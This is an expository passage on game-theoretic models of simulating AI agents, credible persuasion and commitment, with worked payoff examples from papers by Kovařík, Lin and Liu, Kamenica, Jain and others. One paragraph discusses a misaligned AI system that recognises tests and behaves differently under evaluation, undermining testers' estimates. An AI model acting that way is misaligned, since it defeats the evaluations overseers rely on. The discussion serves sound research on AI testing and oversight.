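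In Kovařík and colleagues' model, Bob sends a robot with a fixed output distribution to play a game against Alice. Before she acts, Alice can pay a fixed cost to learn the robot's distribution, though not its realised action, and then play a best response. This is mixed-strategy simulation. The robot never finds out whether she looked. Bob is the leader, and Alice is a follower who must pay to see his commitment.

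Bob can also choose at random which robot to send. As with the three single-move robots in rock-paper-scissors, he chooses before Alice looks, so she can learn which one he chose by examining it.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, had already studied pure-strategy simulation, in which the payer learns the exact action the robot will take. Alice could do this if the robot were a language model at temperature 0, or if she knew its random numbers. The follower who paid to see whether the leader had chosen U or D was also using pure-strategy simulation.

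Both papers start from a trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If it cooperates, Alice and Bob split the profit, and if it defects, it keeps her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

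Without simulation, Bob does better with a defecting robot whenever Alice might trust it. She therefore walks out in every Nash equilibrium, and both players earn nothing.

### Predicting the exact action

Suppose Alice can learn the robot's exact action, but doing so lowers her payoff by 2. She can't always check in equilibrium, because Bob would then always send a cooperating robot, and she would do better to trust it without checking. But if she always did that, Bob would send a defecting robot. Both players therefore have to randomize.

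Let *d* be the probability that Bob sends a defecting robot. If Alice trusts without simulating, she earns 20 − 120*d* on average. If she simulates, she trusts only a cooperating robot and earns 20(1 − *d*) − 2 on average. The two are equal at *d* = 2%. Bob earns 20 from a cooperating robot and 100 from a defecting one that Alice trusts without simulating, so he is indifferent when she simulates 80% of the time. Alice then earns 17.6 on average and Bob 20, close to the 20 each would get from perfect trust.

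Up to about 16.7, the cost of simulation affects Bob's behaviour but not Alice's. Above that, Alice does better by walking out. If the cost fell from 2 to 1, Alice would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent, and Bob would defect only 1% of the time. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, a small change in cost leaves the simulating player's strategy the same and shifts the other player's in proportion, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

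Simulation makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice thinks the robot is less than 10% likely to cooperate, even perfect prediction isn't worth 2 to her, so she walks out without simulating and Bob has no reason to change.

The 2023 paper extends the positive result to generalised trust games, in which both players would earn more than in any Nash equilibrium if Bob could commit to a pure strategy. Except in games with certain ties, low-cost pure-strategy simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. In this equilibrium, Bob usually plays the action he would have committed to but occasionally deviates, and Alice mixes between trusting him and checking. Bob's rate of deviation approaches zero as the cost of simulation does.

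In other games, pure-strategy simulation can hurt the simulator. In one example, Alice earns 2 when nobody can simulate. When simulating reduces her payoff only slightly, there is an additional equilibrium in which she earns only about 1, because simulation lets Bob commit to an action that suits him better. She can choose not to simulate, but Bob chooses his strategy knowing that she might. In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator.

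### Learning only the distribution

Now suppose that the 2 buys Alice only the robot's probability of cooperating, *x*. If she trusts the robot, she expects

20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) = 120*x* − 100.

Bob could send a robot that always cooperates, but Alice would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob would earn more from it. He gains 0.8 for each percentage point he cuts from the cooperation rate, as long as Alice still trusts the robot. At a rate of 102/120, or 85%, her expected profit just covers the cost of simulation. But she has already paid that cost when she sees the rate, so she will trust any robot with an expected payoff to her of at least zero from then on. Bob can therefore lower the rate to 100/120, or about 83.3%. His expected payoff would then be 33.3, and Alice would expect to lose the 2 she spent on simulation.

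Bob can't fix this by choosing randomly among several robots. If Alice sometimes simulates, he does better to replace any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time with one that cooperates exactly that often, since she trusts both. She won't trust a robot below that rate if she simulates it, so it may as well always defect in case she trusts it without simulating. That leaves two robots, and Alice's best response to either earns her nothing. Simulating therefore always leaves her with a net payoff of −2, so she walks out.

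Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party has to invest first, but doesn't because the other could then take the whole return. Both players would gain if Bob could bind himself to send a robot that cooperates 90% of the time. He would earn 28, and Alice would earn 8, or 6 after paying for the simulation. But Bob can't bind himself, because he can still choose a different robot even though each robot's distribution is fixed.

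The same thing happens in the example game. When the follower could pay to see the leader's action, the leader still earned 2, its payoff from a pure commitment. If the follower can pay only to learn the probability of D, the leader sends either an agent that plays D half the time or one that always plays U. L is a best response to both, so the follower plays L without paying to learn the probability, and each player earns 1.

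More generally, Alice gains nothing from learning about the robot if one action is a best response to every robot Bob might send. In the trust game, that action is walking out. Optimal mixed commitments tend to create this problem because they leave the follower indifferent between two responses.

Alice could also solve the hold-up problem herself if she could commit to a stricter standard. Suppose she hands the decision to software that Bob can inspect, and the software rejects any robot that it finds cooperates less than 90% of the time. Bob then sends a 90% robot 98% of the time and a defecting one the other 2%. The software simulates the robot 72% of the time and otherwise accepts it without checking. Alice earns about 5.8 and Bob 28. Both papers rule this out by assuming that Alice always plays a best response to what she learns, and Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that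 this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

### A fallback between trusting and walking out

Alice can profit from learning the distribution if she has a safer way to deal with Bob, the robot. Kovařík and colleagues add an option to trust him partially. For example, she might register her business where taxes are higher but banks are better protected. This reduces the profit for both but limits how much Bob can steal. She registers in secret, so Bob cannot tell whether she has trusted him fully or partially.

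| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Against a robot that cooperates with probability *x*, Alice earns 120*x* − 100 from full trust and 35*x* − 25 from partial trust. The two are equal at

*x* = 75/85, or about 88.2%.

If the rate falls below 88.2%, Alice switches to partial trust, and Bob's payoff from the robot would drop from about 29.4 to 11.8. Bob therefore does not set the rate any lower. At 88.2%, Alice still earns about 5.9 before the cost of simulation, whereas in the original trust game Bob could reduce her payoff to zero.

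In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot and sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice either simulates or trusts partially without simulating. Simulating costs her 2 and saves her 25 if the robot always defects, but gains her nothing otherwise, so she is indifferent if Bob sends the defecting robot 2/25 = 8% of the time. To keep Bob indifferent, she simulates with probability 9/29, or about 31%.

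| Game, with a simulation cost of 2 | What Alice can learn | How often she simulates | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Nothing | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Trust game | Exact action | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| Trust game | Distribution | Never | 0 | 0 |
| With partial trust | Distribution | 31% | 3.41 | 17.24 |

Both players gain from simulation as long as it costs less than 100/21 (about 4.76). Above that, Bob would have to send defecting robots so often to make simulation worthwhile that Alice would prefer to walk out. The equilibrium in which she walks out also exists whatever simulation costs. More generally, mixed-strategy simulation never removes an existing equilibrium, because Alice learns nothing by simulating a Bob who always sends the same robot.

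Kovařík and colleagues prove that low-cost simulation also helps both players in a wider class of games, in which Alice chooses among several levels of trust. At higher levels, both players gain more if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses more if it defects. The proof constructs the same kind of equilibrium, with the second-highest level of trust as Alice's fallback.

One of the theorem's two main conditions is that some lower level of trust has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. In the example, the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If Alice's only alternative to full trust were to lend half as much money, she would stand to gain 10 or lose 50, which is the same ratio as full trust. Both options would then become worthless to her at a cooperation rate of 83.3%, and Bob could again take everything. So a buyer gets no protection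 from simply placing a smaller order, but holding part of the payment in escrow might help.

The other condition is that full trust must be valuable enough to Bob. Suppose full trust gave him only 11 when the robot cooperates and 26 when it defects, barely more than partial trust does. The proposed equilibrium would then fail, because Bob would earn about 12.3 in it but could get 14.3 from a robot that cooperates five times in seven, the lowest rate at which Alice would still trust it partially.

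### When the robot can see what Alice does

Partial trust helps only because the robot cannot recognise it. If it could, Bob would send a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time when Alice trusts it fully and always defects when she trusts it partially. He would earn 33.3 under full trust and 25 under partial trust, compared with 29.4 and 11.8 from the robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time. Partial trust would lose Alice 25, so her only alternative to full trust would be walking out, and she would again have no reason to pay for simulation.

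Kovařík and colleagues generalise this into their main negative theorem. If the robot sees Alice's action before it chooses its own, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. The idea of the proof is that Bob can pick the action he wants Alice to take and have the robot respond as harshly as possible to every other action. He can then have it respond less generously to the chosen action, until Alice gets only what she could have guaranteed herself without any information. Simulating would reduce her payoff below that level, so she never simulates.

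The theorem requires the robot's responses to be efficient, meaning the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that punishes Alice at Bob's expense, such as a sales agent that turns down a profitable offer.

The robot's flexibility hurts Bob as well as Alice in the partial-trust game. Any single robot earns him more if it can react to her choice, but Alice expects this, so he ends up with 0 instead of 17.24. A supplier in Bob's position should want an agent that cannot see how far the buyer trusts it, and should want buyers to know this. The supplier might, for example, have one agent take orders and another fulfil them without seeing the payment terms.

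### When the players also have to coordinate

Alice may also need to know which of several things the robot is going to do. In another of the paper's games, there are two possible projects. The players earn nothing if they choose different projects, and either can opt out for a payoff of 1. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
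| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| **Alice withdraws** | 9 or 10, −99 | 9 or 10, −99 |

Alice gets 9 if she withdraws from the first project and 10 if she withdraws from the second. Without simulation, the robot would defect, so Alice would withdraw and Bob would lose 99. He therefore opts out, Alice does the same, and each earns 1.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob again lowers each robot's cooperation rate until Alice is indifferent between trusting the robot and withdrawing. That rate is 108/119 in the first project and 109/119 in the second. Bob slightly prefers the first project, where he earns 21.85 instead of 21.68, while Alice prefers the second, where she earns 10 instead of 9.

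If simulation costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob chooses Alice's favourite project 78% of the time and his own 22%. Alice simulates with probability 129/130 and otherwise trusts the robot and chooses her favourite project. She earns about 7.8 and Bob about 21.7, far more than the 1 that each would get by opting out. Alice simulates to find out which project the robot has chosen, and Bob can't remove the value of this information by slightly lowering the robot's cooperation rate.

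Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in the same way in other games of this type, provided that the players prefer different projects and Bob does badly enough when Alice withdraws that he won't send a robot that always defects. However, they point out that the equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose his own favourite slightly too often, Alice would always simulate. He would then have no reason to choose her favourite, and once his choice became predictable, she would stop simulating and cooperation would end.

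If the players only have to coordinate and trust isn't an issue, simulation is less valuable. It helps them avoid mismatches when Bob's choice is unpredictable, but they could do at least as well by agreeing on an option in advance.

### When the robot has a secret to keep

Learning the exact action isn't always better for the players than learning only the distribution. The 2023 paper gives an example in which Alice proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Guessing the password correctly would raise Alice's payoff to 200, but a wrong guess would send her to jail with a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk.

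Cheap pure-strategy simulation would let Alice find out the password and steal the money, so Bob declines to join the business. With mixed-strategy simulation, he can have the robot pick its password uniformly at random. Alice would learn only that every password is equally likely, so his money is safe. This works only if Alice examines the robot before it draws the password.

Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to prove that in some games mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, but pure-strategy simulation doesn't. Their example modifies the partial-trust game so that the players can opt out and Bob must protect his profits with a password. The reverse happens in the original trust game, so neither kind of simulation is better for cooperation in general. A supplier whose agent must make credible promises and also keep secrets may want buyers to learn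 the agent's exact action in some situations and only its distribution in others.

### Why there is no quick general test

Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation would help in a given game is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. This holds whether "help" means an equilibrium that is better for both players, for one of them, or by a measure such as their total payoff.

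Their proof combines three smaller games, and the players get nothing unless they choose the same one. Two are identical trust games in which Alice trusts only a robot that never defects. Bob can toss a coin to decide which of these two to play, so Alice earns only 1/2 on average if she guesses. If she simulates, she earns 1 minus the simulation cost, and Bob earns 1.

The third game represents a network that links points in one group to points in another. If some *k* points in one group all link to the same *k* points in the other, the game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1, so the players can do just as well without simulation. Otherwise, their payoffs without simulation are 0, and simulation helps. Finding out whether a network contains this pattern is known to be NP-hard, so finding out whether simulation helps must be hard too.

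Strictly speaking, this argument shows that the problem is co-NP-hard, because simulation helps when the pattern is absent. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer classify a similar question about pure-strategy simulation the same way. In practice, co-NP-hardness is just as discouraging as NP-hardness.

Small games are still tractable. Bob can choose from infinitely many robots, but the only ones that matter are the finitely many at the corners of the regions in which Alice's best response stays the same, like the optimal commitments in an ordinary leadership game. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Pure-strategy simulation is much easier to analyse when it lowers Alice's payoff only slightly. In games without coincidental ties, the time needed to find every equilibrium is then proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

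### How much depends on the assumptions

Like most models of leadership games, this one breaks ties in the leader's favour, so Alice chooses full trust at a cooperation rate of 88.2%. The assumption makes little difference, because Bob could instead send a robot that cooperates 89% of the time, which would lower his payoff by only about 0.6 each time she trusted it fully.

The assumption of a fixed cost is less realistic, because Bob can change the cost by publishing his robot's code or making it harder to understand. In the partial-trust game, he earns 17.24 at any cost below 4.76, so he has a reason to bring the cost below that level but not to reduce it further. Alice gains about 1.24 from each further reduction of 1, so she should be the one to invest in better testing tools. In the original trust game, Bob would be willing to reimburse her for simulating, because he stands to earn 33.3.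 But Kovařík and colleagues warn that a subsidy would tempt her to keep some of the money and examine the robot less carefully.

In this model, only Alice can simulate, the robot she examines is the one she will face, and it behaves the same way in the test as in the real game. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, examine what happens without the last assumption. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an AI system is as likely to be misaligned as not. If a misaligned system would fail each test with a fixed probability of 1%, passing 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But that estimate no longer holds if the system can recognise tests, as it can in the screening model of Chen and colleagues.

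The 61 benchmark problems in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) include some in which an agent faces several tests but can't remember them. A commercial solver that looks for the best possible policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching, a family of methods that researchers had mostly used for large zero-sum games, quickly found policies that the agent could not improve by changing a single decision. Evaluators could use these methods to estimate how a strategic agent would respond to a test design before running the test.

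In repeated games, Alice could also vary how often she checks. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a willingness to monitor a partner less often, which saves the effort of checking its actions every round.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that one payment reveals the whole distribution. Alice would normally have to run the robot several times and count how often it cooperated, a form of simulation that Kovařík and colleagues leave for future work. In the original trust game, both players do better when Alice sees a small sample than when she knows the distribution exactly. Suppose Alice can pay 2 for five trial runs and trusts the robot only if it cooperates in all of them. A robot that cooperates 90% of the time would fail this test about 41% of the time, so shading is no longer worthwhile.

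The equilibrium is then the same as with pure-strategy simulation. 98% of the time, Bob sends a robot that always cooperates, and otherwise he sends one that always defects. Alice runs the trials with probability 80% and otherwise trusts the robot without testing it. Alice earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20. If Bob switched to the robot that cooperates 90% of the time, he would earn only 18.8. Alice also has good reason to stick to her rule, because even four cooperations out of five suggest a rate of 80%, below the 83.3% she needs. With a thousand runs, however, she would find it hard to reject a robot that had cooperated 900 times, and Bob could start shading again.

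## When only overall frequencies are visible

Trial runs show how an agent behaves in one kind of situation, but often the only public figures are overall frequencies. The operator of a shopping assistant might publish that the assistant recommends buying in 60% of cases, without saying which cases those are. Very different policies can produce that same overall distribution.

Suppose the assistant inspects used cars. Everyone knows that 30% of the cars are good and sees that the assistant passes 60%. If it passes all the good cars and fills the remaining places with bad ones, half of the cars it passes are good. If it passes only bad cars, none are. Both policies, and any mix of them, produce the same totals. An observer would need one more number, such as the share of good cars that pass, to determine which policy the assistant uses. With *k* kinds of case and *l* messages, an observer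 who knows how often each kind and each message occurs needs (*k* − 1)(*l* − 1) more numbers to determine the policy, or 36 for ten kinds of case and five messages.

An operator can change its policy without changing how often each output appears overall, and observers who see only those totals cannot detect the deviation. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) works out when such a deviation would benefit whoever makes it. The paper starts from Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this model, a sender knows the facts of each case and a receiver has to act without knowing them. The sender acts as leader by publicly committing to a disclosure policy, which gives the probability of each message for each possible set of facts. The receiver hears a message, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses a best response.

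Lin and Liu assume the sender is committed only to how often it sends each message. They call a policy credible if, given how the receiver responds, no other policy with the same message frequencies would leave the sender better off.

### The used-car seller

In their first example, a seller labels each car "pass" or "fail" and a buyer decides whether to buy it at a fixed price. The seller's payoff comes first.

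| | Buyer buys | Buyer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Good car (30%)** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bad car (70%)** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller always prefers a sale, but an unsold good car is still worth something to it. The buyer buys only if the car is at least 50% likely to be good. Without information, that likelihood is 30%, so nothing sells and the seller earns 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 per car.

A seller that could commit to a full policy would pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones. Passed good cars and passed bad cars would each make up 30% of the stock, so a passed car would be 50% likely to be good, which is just enough for the buyer to buy it. The seller would sell 60% of its cars and earn 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

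Now suppose buyers can check only that 60% of cars pass. The seller can fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones in their place. It still sells 60% of its stock, and it also keeps the good cars, so it earns

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5.

The buyer's average payoff falls from 0 to −0.6. Since buyers can foresee this, they have no reason to trust a "pass".

A more honest policy wouldn't help. Suppose buyers buy after seeing some label. They must then think the car is at least 50% likely to be good, and since only 30% of all cars are good, there must be another label after which they don't buy. The seller can take a good car with the first label and a bad car with the second and swap their labels. Before the swap, it earns 2 from the good car and 0 from the bad one. Afterwards, it earns 1 from the good car and 2 from the bad one. Each swap therefore gains the seller 1 without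 changing how often each label appears. This is true even of a seller that passes exactly the good cars. No label that leads to a sale is credible, so the seller can't earn more than 0.3.

### The school that keeps its word

The second example has the same proportions as the first. A school grades its students "pass" or "fail", and 30% of them have high ability. An employer, whose payoffs match the buyer's, hires only students who are at least 50% likely to have high ability. The school earns 2 when a high-ability student gets a job, 1 when a low-ability student does, and nothing when a student isn't hired.

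The school's best policy under full commitment is again to pass every strong student and 3/7 of the weak ones, which earns it 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. If it passed only weak students at the same pass rate, it would earn 0.6. The school therefore has no incentive to cheat, and employers who see only the pass rate can rely on the policy.

| Policy | Seller earns | School earns |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.3 | 0 |
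| Pass all good cases and 3/7 of bad ones | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Same pass rate, but only bad cases pass | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Once the number of passes is fixed, the sender can decide only who gets them. A sale is worth 1 more to the seller than no sale if the car is good, and 2 more if it is bad, so the seller would rather give its passes to bad cars. The school gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, so it gives its passes to strong students, which is also what the employer wants. Lin and Liu prove that comparing how the two sides' gains change with quality settles many cases. If the sender's gain from a higher action rises with quality while the receiver's falls, or the other way round, the sender can't credibly convey any useful information. If both gains rise with quality and the receiver has only two actions, the sender can credibly get as much as it would with full commitment.

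A shopping assistant whose operator earns a higher margin on poor products is in the seller's position, and publishing its recommendation rate will not convince anyone who knows about the margins. If the operator earns more when customers keep what they buy, the assistant's position is closer to the school's.

### The general condition

With more than two kinds of case, a sender may be able to gain by rotating three or more of them even when swapping any two would bring no gain. For example, an assistant might serve three equally common kinds of customer, whose right products are A, B and C respectively. Its operator gains 1 for each customer it moves from the right product to the next one (A to B, B to C, C to A) and loses 2 for each one it moves the other way. Swapping two kinds moves one customer forward for each one it moves back, a net loss of 1 per pair. Moving one customer of each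 kind forward gains 3 and leaves each product's total unchanged.

Lin and Liu's condition, cyclical monotonicity, covers all such rotations. Take any list of pairs of facts and actions, (θ₁, *a*₁) to (θₙ, *a*ₙ), that occur under the policy. Keep the facts in place, move each action one step along, and bring the first action round to the end, so that *a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*₁. The sender must not gain from this:

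Σᵢ *u*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ *u*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁),

where *u* is the sender's payoff. The used-car policy fails with a list of just two pairs. A sold good car and an unsold bad car earn 2 + 0 = 2, while an unsold good car and a sold bad one earn 1 + 2 = 3. For the school the two sums are 2 and 1, so the condition holds.

Lin and Liu prove that a policy is credible exactly when it meets this condition. A rotation never changes the totals, so a profitable one would be a deviation that observers could not detect. Conversely, they show that any change of policy that preserves the totals is a combination of rotations, or can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one. Long rotations split into shorter ones, so only finitely many need to be checked.

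Every policy is credible if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, because both sides of the inequality then add up the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the used-car seller has no use for an unsold car, good or bad. It earns 1.2 from the committed policy and the same after any exchange of labels, so it can persuade buyers as well as a fully committed seller could, just by publishing its pass rate and sticking to it. Every policy is also credible if the payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the facts and another that depends only on the action.

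This credibility is weak, however, because the seller neither gains nor loses by passing only bad cars, while the buyer would lose 0.6. Even a tiny bonus for clearing bad stock would give the seller a reason to do it. An assistant on a flat commission has no reason either to deceive its users or to look after them.

Lin and Liu also judge a policy by its results over many cases, which may be too lenient. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a credit agency that earns 0 when a lender rejects a borrower, 1 for a small loan and 10 for a huge one. Half of all borrowers will repay. The lender offers a small loan if repayment is at least 30% likely and a huge one only if repayment is certain. Full disclosure earns the agency 5 on average, and since its payoffs don't depend on who repays, the policy is credible by Lin and Liu's standard.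 But each time the agency reports a bad borrower it earns 0, whereas disclosing nothing would have earned it 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that the sender never send a message that leaves it worse off than no disclosure. The agency can then certify only 2/7 of borrowers as safe and must give the rest the same report, which earns it about 3.57 on average. Neither standard is always stricter, since in other games the best policy that meets Zhang and colleagues' requirement earns the sender more than the best credible one.

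Aligned incentives are not always enough either when the receiver has more than two actions. In one of Lin and Liu's games, the sender earns 0.80 by disclosing nothing and could earn about 0.84 with full commitment. The best policy uses two messages that mix good and bad cases in different proportions. But a sender with aligned incentives would rather move the good cases to the higher message and the bad ones to the lower. The receiver would then respond with extreme actions that the sender dislikes, so the whole gain disappears.

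### When buyers set the price

The fixed price doesn't cause the seller's trouble. Lin and Liu also analyse a market for lemons, George Akerlof's 1970 model in which only sellers know the quality of their goods. In their version, two buyers bid for a car that is always worth more to them than to the seller.

Suppose half the cars are worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to a buyer, and the other half $8,000 and $9,000. A random car is worth $6,000 to a buyer, but at that price the seller would keep the good ones. Only bad cars sell, at $3,000, and the seller's average payoff is $5,500. Honest labels would let every car sell at its value to buyers and raise the average to $6,000. But if buyers trusted the labels, the seller could reverse them and still label half the cars good and half bad. It would then sell the bad cars for $9,000 each and keep the good ones, for an average payoff of $8,500.

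Lin and Liu prove that in this market no credible disclosure earns the seller more than the best outcome without disclosure. If cars sold up to a higher quality under one label than under another, the seller could swap the labels of cars just below the higher cut-off with those of worse cars just above the lower one. It would then sell the worse cars at the higher price and keep the better ones. So the cut-off must be the same for every label, and a market without labels then has an equilibrium in which at least as many cars sell. This is discouraging because honest labels would let every car sell, and the seller would choose complete honesty if it could commit to that.

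### Commitment and unequal treatment

Both the seller and the school would like to treat identical cases differently, randomly passing 3/7 of the bad ones and failing the rest. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) compares full commitment with cheap talk, in which the sender chooses each message freely after seeing the facts. It shows that commitment makes the sender strictly better off if and only if a committed sender strictly gains by randomising. This result assumes finitely many actions and possible facts, and leaves aside coincidences among the payoffs.

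For one half of the argument, suppose a committed sender's best policy is deterministic, so each set of facts always leads to the same message. Barring coincidences, the receiver strictly prefers its response to each message over any alternative. The sender could then occasionally send a different message without changing any response. If doing so ever helped the sender, the policy would not have been the best one. So for every set of facts, the sender already prefers the message the policy prescribes and would send it without commitment. This resembles the earlier result for leadership games, where a pure optimal commitment already belongs to a Nash equilibrium.

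The randomness can come from irrelevant details instead of a random draw. Kamenica and Lin call a grading scheme unfair if it gives different grades to students who are alike in everything that matters to the school or to employers. A deterministic scheme can be unfair in this sense by responding to irrelevant attributes. An assistant at temperature 0 can likewise treat equivalent cases differently, for instance if its recommendation depends on the order of the options in its prompt. One of Foster's models made choices that depended on this order.

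Many schools commit to rules about their overall grade distribution. The University of Chicago Law School fixes the share of students who receive each narrow range of grades, and the university's business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. If such a rule makes a school better off, Kamenica and Lin's theorem implies that the school's ideal scheme would be unfair, treating some identical students differently. By the same reasoning, an operator that profits from binding its assistant to a published recommendation rate would ideally have it treat some identical cases differently. But Kamenica and Lin acknowledge that a school may have other reasons for a cap, such as stopping professors from avoiding complaints by giving high grades.

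Commitment can still help when randomisation is banned. In the standard illustration, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Under cheap talk, where the prosecutor cannot commit, the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. A committed prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases by randomising, and in 30% with a deterministic policy.

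If the receiver has *n* actions and payoffs are drawn uniformly at random, commitment has no value in at least 1/*n*ⁿ of cases, and the share approaches this lower bound as the number of possible facts grows. The bound is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27 for three. When there are many possible facts, in nearly all of these cases the sender already gets its favourite action every time by asking for it.

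### How totals come to bind the sender

So far the message frequencies have been fixed by assumption. Lin and Liu also describe a game in which the sender may choose any policy and the receiver sees the resulting message frequencies before acting. If the frequencies differ from what the receiver expected, it treats the messages as meaningless. A sender that earns at least the worst payoff it could get without disclosure then has no reason to change the frequencies, so letting the receiver see them is enough to commit the sender to them. The pure-strategy equilibria are exactly the credible policies that give the sender at least this payoff.

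Real totals come from a limited number of cases. In Lin and Liu's finite version, the sender privately sees *N* random cases and must fill a fixed quota for each message. If a school with ten students set its quota at six passes, employers would hire nobody. In rare years more than six students are strong and some of them must fail, so on average slightly fewer than half of those who pass would be strong. With a quota of five, about 59% of those who pass are strong, and the school earns 0.79 per student. With 100 students, it can pass 59 and earn 0.89 per student, close to the 0.9 of the exact model. Lin and Liu prove that a credible policy has close finite counterparts when *N* is large, provided that both sides strictly prefer what they are doing. The flat-commission seller does not meet this condition because it is indifferent about which cars to pass.

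A receiver that deals with the sender repeatedly can also enforce the overall frequencies itself. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a sender that never finds out what the receiver did and a receiver that never learns the facts. In the main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with equal probability. The lawmaker gets 4 from the good reform, 0 from the bad one and 3 from doing nothing, so it adopts a reform only if that reform is at least 75% likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if it adopts reform 1 and 0 if it does nothing, regardless of which reform is good.

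In a single round without commitment, the think tank can get no more than 1. If it has to recommend each reform half the time, it can tell the truth and earn 3/2. It does better if it has to recommend reform 1 only a third of the time. It then recommends reform 1 only when that is the good one, and recommends reform 2 in the other two thirds of cases. Reform 2 is good in exactly 75% of these, so the lawmaker follows the advice and the think tank earns

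1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3,

which is as much as it could earn with full commitment.

To enforce the split, the lawmaker divides time into blocks of, say, 300 decisions and allows 100 recommendations of reform 1 and 200 of reform 2 in each. Once the think tank has used up the quota for one reform, the lawmaker treats any further recommendation of it as a recommendation of the other. A think tank that always recommends reform 2 gets it 200 times and then reform 1 for the rest of the block, so it earns 5/3 as before. Jain proves that this method can achieve, in the long run, every equilibrium payoff of the model with fixed frequencies and any average of such payoffs across different frequencies.

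The weakness is that the lawmaker needs the discipline to act against advice it believes, which is sometimes necessary near the end of a block. With honest advice, this happens in about 2% of decisions in a block of 300 and about 0.2% in a block of 30,000. Jain's solution concept allows such small departures from the best response. An earlier analysis by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos does not, and under it repetition gives a sender like this think tank no advantage. Software that applies the quotas automatically would avoid the problem. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) supports the choice of rule, finding that a fixed quota on the receiver's decisions is optimal even among rules under which the sender is also asked to report its private information.

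If the facts tend to persist from one decision to the next, the order of messages contains information that the totals omit. In another of Jain's examples, the sender reports truthfully in every odd round and repeats its message in the next even round, and the receiver permanently stops listening if the two ever differ. The receiver's average payoff is 7/3, while no equilibrium based on totals alone gives it more than 2. When the facts are independent from round to round, such patterns add nothing. Quotas also don't help with the used-car seller, who would choose to fill them with bad cars.

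### An informed AI that cannot commit to silence

Sometimes the best policy is to say nothing, and even that may need commitment. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two games in which a well-informed AI tries to help a defender but leaves the defender worse off. In the second, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which and can publish proof before the attacker chooses what to do. Payoffs are listed with the defender's first.

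| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI present, staying silent whether the defender is strong or weak isn't stable, because when the defender is strong, the AI can prove it, deter the attack and raise the defender's payoff to 3. The attacker knows this, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. The defender then gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, each half the time, for an average of −3.5.

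The first game shows that private advice can also hurt the defender. The defender can guess which of two equally likely states holds or decline to guess, and a wrong guess gives the defender −10. The attacker simultaneously chooses between L and R. Without the AI, the defender declines to guess, the attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3. An AI that can privately tell the defender the state will always do so, because a correct guess earns the defender 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects a correct guess and switches to L, which leaves the defender with 2.

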